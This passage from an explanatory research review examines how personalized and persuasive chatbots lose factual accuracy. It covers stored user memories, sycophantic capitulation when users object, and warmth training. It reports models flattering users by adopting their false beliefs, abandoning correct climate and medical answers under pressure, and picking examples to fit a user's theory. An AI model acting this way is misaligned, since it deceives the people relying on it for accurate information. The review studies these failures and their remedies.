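- **Mixed:** h − v if p ≥ τ; otherwise h + γ(p − 0.5)s

The threshold τ determines when to remove the history's effect completely, and γ sets the strength of the soft adjustment. With γ = 3 and p = 0.7, the soft version adds 0.6s, which moves the activations towards factual answers. With p = 0.2, it subtracts 0.9s, which makes the answer more personal.

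The next table averages the results over the twelve combinations of model and personalization method.

| Version | Factual questions correct (%) | Personal questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.3 | 36.0 |
| Hard | 79.4 | 30.6 |
| Soft | 28.7 | 36.0 |
| Mixed | 78.9 | 34.7 |

The hard version recovers the most facts but loses correct personal answers, about a quarter of them on Llama, where the loss was worst. The soft version loses nothing on average but corrects few factual errors. The mixed version is the best compromise because it keeps almost all of the hard version's factual gain while losing 1.3 points on personal questions.

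Part of the mixed version's advantage may come from its settings. On Llama, it removed the history's effect only when p reached 0.5, while the hard version did so from 0.25 or 0.4, depending on the personalization method. The soft adjustment always favours personalization when p is below 0.5, so on Llama the mixed version either strengthened the history's effect or removed it.

Builders would have to tune these settings for their own systems. Sun and colleagues describe the good range for τ as fairly consistent, but their chosen values for the mixed version run from 0.07 to 0.69. FPPS also requires access to the model's activations, so the developer of a commercial model could add it, but a campaign using that model through an API could not.

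### What the probe detects

The probe may not detect distortion at all. Its examples of harmful history were all factual questions that the model got wrong because of the history, while its examples of useful history were all personal questions that the model could answer only with the history. A probe that only told factual questions from personal ones would therefore separate the two groups perfectly.

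The benchmark can't settle this, because it contains the same two kinds of question. When the researchers replaced the probe's output with random values, the mixed version's overall score on Llama with retrieved passages fell from 57.6% to 31.0%. So the probe's output is useful, but it would also be useful if it only identified the type of question.

Researchers could test the probe on factual questions that the model still answers correctly with the history in its prompt. The probe should give these questions a low p if it detects distortion, but a high p if it only recognises factual questions.

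If the probe only recognises factual questions, a builder could instead use a classifier to identify them and leave the user's history out of those prompts. This guardrail would be much simpler and would work with any model, including commercial ones.

*PersonaDual* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared a separate classifier of this kind with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to choose between objective and personalized reasoning before it answered. On five tests of knowledge and mathematics, adding a randomly chosen user description to the prompt lowered the trained model's score only slightly, from 54.7% to 54.0%. The version with a separate classifier scored 51.6% with the random description. When the description suited the question's subject, the trained model's score rose to 57.5%. Always removing personal information from factual questions would give up that gain.

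Neither approach easily handles a question that needs both kinds of information. If someone asks a campaign's chatbot, "Would a flat tax cost me more?", the answer depends on tax rates and on the user's income. Removing the history removes the income, but keeping it also keeps anything else that might distort the facts. Such questions are probably common in persuasive conversations, but PFQABench does not include them.

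### Smaller effects on ordinary questions

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, asked models multiple-choice questions from existing tests, first alone and then with a user preference, such as a liking for concise answers. Their breakage rate is the share of correct answers that became wrong once they added the preference, which is close to Sun and colleagues' definition. The rate was 5% for GPT-4.1, 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for the small model Mistral-7B. Mixing in irrelevant preferences made little difference to the rate in all but one model.

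Some of this breakage may not be factual error, because scoring depended on the letter of the chosen option, and models left it out more often when the prompt included a preference. The preferences also concerned the kind of answer a user liked, not what the user believed.

Bensal and colleagues tested how stored beliefs affect newer models, using three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. In a simulated earlier conversation, a user expressed a misconception that pointed to a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 then answered questions on science and medicine. With the memory systems, between 2.6% and 3.7% of the answers it had first got right switched to the user's wrong option, compared with 1.3% when the model answered again without any history. On moral dilemmas with a widely accepted answer, the rate with memory was between 18% and 41%. A strong model may therefore be much less likely to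 adopt a user's mistakes about science than a user's mistaken values.

Other models were less resistant. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired factual questions with memories that should not count as evidence, such as a user's fondness for a city when the question is about a country's capital. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.3% without memory and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven memory systems. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that elaborate memory systems tended to cause more inappropriate personalization than simple retrieval.

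A user profile can make a model less accurate even without retrieved memories. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a user profile, retrieved conversations, both or neither. The profile consistently caused the largest loss of accuracy on standard test questions. Profile-based systems like the election bot may have the same problem.

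### Why one model scores both 3% and 59%

The most worrying results for leading models come from PersistBench, in which Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether stored beliefs or traits made 18 models agree with a user when they should have been objective. GPT-5.2 failed on 59% of the test items, Claude Opus 4.5 on 87.5% and Gemini 3 Pro on all of them. However, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's wrong answer only about 3% of the time in Bensal and colleagues' science test.

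The tests differ in three ways that help explain the gap. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that drew bad replies from other models, so their items are much harder than typical ones. They also asked each model three times and counted one bad reply as a failure. If each reply independently had a 26% chance of being bad, about 59% of items would fail. Finally, a language model judged whether the memories had influenced the reply inappropriately, which can happen without a factual error.

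PersistBench is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but its failure rates are not estimates of everyday performance. Measuring that requires the histories and questions of real users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, for which they collected two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people. Of the kinds of context they tested, memory profiles were associated with the largest increase in agreement with the user. They did not measure the accuracy of factual claims.

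### How a correction gets lost

Bensal and colleagues traced much of the harm to the notes that memory systems extract. GPT-5.2 was no more likely to adopt the user's mistake about science when the prompt contained the whole earlier conversation than when it contained no history. The conversation included the assistant's replies, but a memory system may keep only what the user said, storing a note such as "User believes antibiotics cure flu" without the explanation of why this is wrong.

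The three systems handled corrections differently. With Zep, models adopted the user's mistake about science 8.5% of the time if the assistant had supported the user in the earlier conversation and 3.6% of the time if it had disagreed. With Mem0, the assistant's disagreement made much less difference, and the user's reply mattered more. On the moral questions, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction.

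This could undermine a debunking chatbot that talks to the same person more than once. If a believer is only partly persuaded and never admits a mistake, the software may save the conspiracy theory without the rebuttal. The next conversation would begin with the theory in the prompt. Bensal and colleagues found that including the assistant's replies when creating notes, or storing a summary of the whole conversation, reduced the problem without making the system worse at recalling facts.

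Keeping the whole conversation in the prompt does not always prevent errors. In Xiang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 61.7% this way, no better than with some of the memory systems tested.

### Guardrails outside the model

One option is to give the model fewer memories, which Pulipaka and colleagues tested by admitting only those close enough in meaning to the question. Their strictest setting cut the failure rate for unwarranted agreement from 88% to 14%, but the model then failed on 97% of the tasks that needed a memory, up from 20%. When they had a second model choose the memories, it mostly kept the useful ones but hardly reduced unwarranted agreement. A belief about vaccines is relevant to a question about vaccines, so a relevance filter will tend to let it through.

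Another option is a warning in the prompt. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. This helped when a memory conflicted with evidence and the model had the full dialogue, but it lowered performance by 13 to 21 points on tasks that needed personalization. Pulipaka and colleagues had better results with an automatically optimised prompt, with instructions to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts.

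Okite and colleagues' method, Pref-Aligner, instead has one model answer the question without seeing the user's preferences and another then edit the answer to suit them. For Llama 3 70B, this cut the breakage rate from 5.6% to just over 1%. Editing a persuasive chatbot's reply leaves more room for new errors than editing a multiple-choice answer, as the news app's rewrites showed.

Stored memories can make a model less accurate even when they are true. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) chose test questions whose memories were both correct and relevant. Adding the memories lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 75 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

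The MemAdapter system assesses how each memory might mislead in different situations, then writes an instruction about what that memory may influence in the current answer. It also checks that each main part of the answer has a suitable source. In one example, a memory correctly records that the user is a cardiologist. This is a good reason to use technical language, but not to recommend the treatment the user prefers when the patient's test results favour another.

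A chatbot promoting the preferred treatment could use the same memory to mislead the user with a true statement, such as that a cardiologist has good reason to trust their own judgement.

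## User disagreement and friendly tone: whether correct answers hold in conversation

Even without any stored history, a user can lead a model to change a correct answer just by disagreeing with it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, is a particular risk for persuasive chatbots because they often talk to people who disagree with them. In the PersuaBot tests, some systems made more unsupported claims when simulated users resisted. A friendly tone, which a builder might choose to win people over, can make the problem worse.

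### Why models learn to agree

Late in training, developers typically ask people which of two replies to the same message is better, then train the model to write replies like the preferred ones. If people sometimes choose a well-written reply that agrees with them over a correct one that doesn't, the model learns to agree. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier research that traced sycophancy partly to such choices.

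Training on human preferences can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. Sycophancy was already well established before the models learned from human preferences, and that stage raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

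One test measured how often models abandoned correct answers to maths and medical questions after a user objected. Preference training lowered this rate for two of the three models, from 53% to 48% and from 51% to 45%, and raised it for the third, from 61% to 64%. The models have three to eight billion parameters, so larger commercial models may differ. But a model may still be sycophantic even if its developer collects better human ratings, because much of the sycophancy comes from text used earlier in training.

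### Fifteen models under pressure about climate science

UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report on up to 33 leading models, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The best models answered between 88% and 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, according to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news story carried by Global Issues.

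The researchers then challenged 15 models on answers they had got right. The simulated user first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally presented fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some ended up denying that climate change is mainly caused by carbon dioxide. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed.

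News reports differ on another figure. In Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026), eight out of ten models changed their responses after mild disagreement or a plausible fabricated claim. In the UN's story, about eight in ten *of the answers that changed* did so at the first sign of disagreement. If the models started at about 90% accuracy, a fall of 31 to 35 points means they lost between a third and two-fifths of their correct answers, not 80% as either figure might suggest.

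The timing of the changes matters more than the exact figure. A model with no search tool can't check a fabricated study, so it may reasonably become somewhat less certain when a user cites one. But if the UN's version is right, most of the changes came before the user had offered any evidence.

The report also found that even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. This matters for guardrails such as WikiChat and PersuaBot, which use a model to make this kind of judgement about every claim they check, though usually on simpler material.

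Models did even worse on questions about how climate policies work in combination. Kitson reports that the researchers asked 656 such questions and compared the answers with a simulation called En-ROADS. The models averaged 33.8%, and guessing would score 33.3%. A campaign chatbot that argues for a package of policies may therefore be unreliable on what the package would achieve, even if it describes the underlying science correctly.

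### Seven models under repeated false statements

A study of seven older models ranks them, whereas the UN's story doesn't rank the 15 it covers. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes how researchers repeated false statements in long conversations with the models and, in a separate test, argued with them more and more forcefully. The researchers also tested whether the models would correct their errors when given a second chance.

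GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. A researcher's article in The Laconia Daily Sun also ranks Claude as the most resistant to falsehoods about films and novels, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further back. All seven models in the Arizona study were more vulnerable on obscure topics.

DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest to persuade, but this result is doubtful because it depended mostly on sarcastic replies, which the researchers could not interpret reliably. A scorer could mistake a sarcastic "Of course the Earth is flat" for a real concession.

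Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again. A test that records only the final answer would miss these reversals, and a user who left halfway through might leave with the wrong answer. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when they got a second chance, which suggests that a separate check on the reply could catch some of these mistakes.

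### When changing an answer is reasonable

A chatbot that never changes its mind would be no better, since users are sometimes right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. The paper uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, as its reference point. For an objection from a user, the rule is:

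new odds = old odds × (chance of an objection if the answer is right ÷ chance of an objection if it is wrong)

Suppose users are half as likely to object to a right answer as to a wrong one. If a model assigns its answer a 90% probability of being right, the odds are 9 to 1. An objection lowers them to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, so the model should keep the answer. If the initial probability is only 60%, an objection lowers it to 43%, which is a good reason to recheck the answer.

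When a chatbot is trying to persuade a user, the user's objection is usually weak evidence that the chatbot is wrong. Someone who believes that NASA staged the Moon landing is about as likely to object when the chatbot's facts are right as when they are wrong, so the objection should barely change the odds that the chatbot made a mistake. But if the user offers a specific counter-argument or a source, the chatbot should assess it on its merits.

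*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both the harm and the benefit of objections that give no reason. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU) and school science (ARC). A simulated user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model replied and gave a final answer. Lee limited the reply to about 70 words in one version (190 for OLMo) and about 750 in the other. The table lists the short-limit result first, then the long-limit result.

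| Model and test | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 8.4 → 13.6 | 12.3 → 43.2 | −1.3 → +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 13.0 → 12.6 | 21.8 → 43.1 | −2.6 → +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 3.6 → 3.6 | 21.3 → 49.6 | −0.1 → +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 16.9 → 19.7 | 27.3 → 33.7 | +1.2 → +2.2 |

When allowed to reason, the Qwen models corrected more than 40% of their wrong answers, and the challenge made them more accurate overall. OLMo's gains could be due to chance.

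The models may have improved more because they reasoned than because the user objected. They gave their first answer as a single letter with no working, so the challenge was their first chance to think the question through. A neutral request to explain the answer might have helped just as much. *Not One Belief* reports a less encouraging result, in which unsupported challenges led models to abandon correct answers, but neither challenges nor repeated questions led them to correct wrong ones.

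Lee also gives a formula for whether objections help or harm overall:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the share of first answers that are right, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after an objection, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, accuracy changes by 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, a gain of 5.7 points. Objections raise accuracy only when a is below c ÷ (c + k), which is 76% in this case.

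A more accurate chatbot can therefore lose more accuracy when users disagree with it. If a chatbot's claims were 96% accurate and it responded to objections at the same rates as Qwen3-4B, challenging every claim would lower its accuracy by about 11 percentage points. A leading model would probably abandon fewer right answers, but builders should still measure how much accuracy changes when users object.

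### Why resistance alone is a poor target

The UNESCO test challenged only correct answers, so it could detect answers getting worse after a challenge, but not improving. A model could get a perfect score by ignoring every challenge.

Some remedies make models less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. Lee altered the internal activations of Qwen3-4B to make it keep its answers. At one setting, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change. Lee did not let the model reason before its final answer in this test, and it may be easier to stop a model abandoning right answers without also stopping it correcting wrong ones when it can reason first. Telling the model in the system prompt not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, though Lee tried this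 only with short replies.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) sets out a test that would expose a merely stubborn model. It compares four conditions:

- The model answers with no second message from the user.
- The user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure.
- The user supplies a reference note with genuine evidence.
- The user presents the same evidence as a personal opinion.

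A good model keeps its answer in the second condition and corrects its mistakes in the third and fourth. The last two use identical evidence, so any difference in the model's responses shows how much they depend on who appears to be presenting it. *BeliefScope* (2026) argues that researchers should vary evidence and pressure independently, because otherwise they can't tell which changed a model's answer.

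A fair test of a persuasive chatbot should also allow replies of normal length and challenge the chatbot's wrong claims as well as its correct ones. It should include a neutral request to check again, to isolate the effect of disagreement, and some false evidence, since real users will often present it. Researchers should score the whole reply as well as the final position. OLMo abandoned only about a fifth of its correct answers, but it opened about 80% of its replies with concessions such as "You're right", which many users would reasonably read as agreement.

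### Whether evidence in the prompt helps a model hold firm

Retrieval gives a model evidence to rely on when a user disagrees, but the model may still give in. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 open models and 770 claims from two official assessments of climate change in the United States. In the assessments, each claim has a confidence rating of very high, high, medium or low, and the models had to choose the right one.

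The researchers supplied the claim alone or with up to three texts: a summary of the evidence, a description of what remains uncertain, and the authors' explanation of their confidence. They also varied the user's message, and in one version the user said that several researchers considered the evidence weak. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings under this appeal to authority. Each column adds one text to those before it.

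| Model | Claim only | Plus evidence | Plus uncertainties | Plus stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |

The evidence summary helped Mistral and Qwen a lot, but Llama and Gemma did worse with it, and worse still when they also had the list of uncertainties. All four models did best with the authors' explanation of their confidence. That explanation uses the same standard terms as the ratings, so it probably came close to revealing the answer, yet the models still got 41% to 53% of the ratings wrong.

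Several features of the test may exaggerate the problem. The user's message ended with the instruction "Please rate it accordingly", so some models may have been following that instruction rather than agreeing with the user's opinion. The models could answer only with a letter, and Lee's results suggest that this makes them less likely to recover from a mistake. The scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that always chose "high" would get 54% right. Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% both with and without the appeal to authority, but its score may have stayed the same only because it gave nearly everything the same rating.

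Even so, the results suggest that the fact bases used for debunking should pair each open question, such as a gunman's motive, with a statement of what is well established. Those fact bases listed open questions alongside confirmed facts, and an open question gives a doubtful user a reason to dispute the answer. The researchers gave the models fixed texts and a single user message, so the study doesn't show how a full retrieval system would perform in a long argument.

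A builder could also limit the claim check to the claim and the retrieved passages, so that a user's insistence can't affect the result. The chatbot could still revise its answer when the user brings a source, because the system could assess the source's reliability and then add it to the passages.

### Training a model to be warmer

Many developers want their chatbots to seem friendly, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warmer can reduce their accuracy (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025). The final version in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), has a more cautious title and an additional control.

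The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies. The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

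Training models to be warmer raised their error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. Across the four tests, the average increase ranged from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees, while the original gently corrects the mistake.

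Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth was responsible. They ran four checks:

- **General ability.** Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.
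- **Cold training.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- **Prompting.** Instructions to be warm in the system prompt, with no training at all, also reduced accuracy, though by less and not as consistently.

Cold training is the most convincing of these checks, because it used the same questions and training procedure but did not produce the same harm. The *Nature* version added GPT-4o to this check, which had previously covered only two open models. The warm and cold replies may still differ in more than warmth. Cold replies are more direct, for instance, and directness alone could make a model more willing to contradict someone.

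The check on refusals is less conclusive, because Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training does make models easier to talk into producing harmful output.

The prompting result matters most for persuasive chatbots, since the system prompt is the easiest place to set their tone. When users stated a wrong belief, a prompt asking for warmth lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. The election bot used such a prompt when it expected empathy to persuade a reader. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they have not tested whether this keeps models both warm and honest.

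### Wrong answers from a friendly chatbot

A chatbot's warmth can also make users more likely to accept its mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly, and participants could check anything online. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, and the chatbot sometimes chose the Anopheles mosquito instead of the correct answer, the Champawat tigress.

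People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Being able to check the answers did not solve this problem, because whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, and some checked everything while others never did. A browser extension recorded the sites they visited. People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. The researchers did not assign people to either method, so the AI tools may not have caused the difference.

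The experiment may understate how much people check answers that matter to them, because participants earned 10 pence for each question they answered, whether or not they were right. But users of a persuasive chatbot usually aren't rewarded for accuracy either.

A button that checks the answer may help more than general access to the web. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people each sent one question to a supposed AI health assistant and received false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the claims more credible when the assistant's style was more conversational.

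Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked the reply against evidence, which was optional for some and required for others. The rest had neither. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked it.

People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the required button is the better test of whether checking works. Because the assistant's information was always false, the experiment can't show whether the button helped people tell true from false or just made them trust the chatbot less. A builder would need to test the same button on correct replies. If it lowered trust in those too, it would make an accurate chatbot less persuasive without making its users better informed.

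Checking individual claims also fails when a chatbot agrees with someone through its choice of examples. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that this can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose someone suspects that a herbal tea cures colds and asks a chatbot about it. A sycophantic chatbot might respond with five accounts of people who drank the tea and recovered within a week. All five are true, so a verification button would confirm each one. The user treats them as independent pieces of evidence and becomes more confident, even though the chatbot picked them to fit the user's theory and most colds clear up in about a week anyway.
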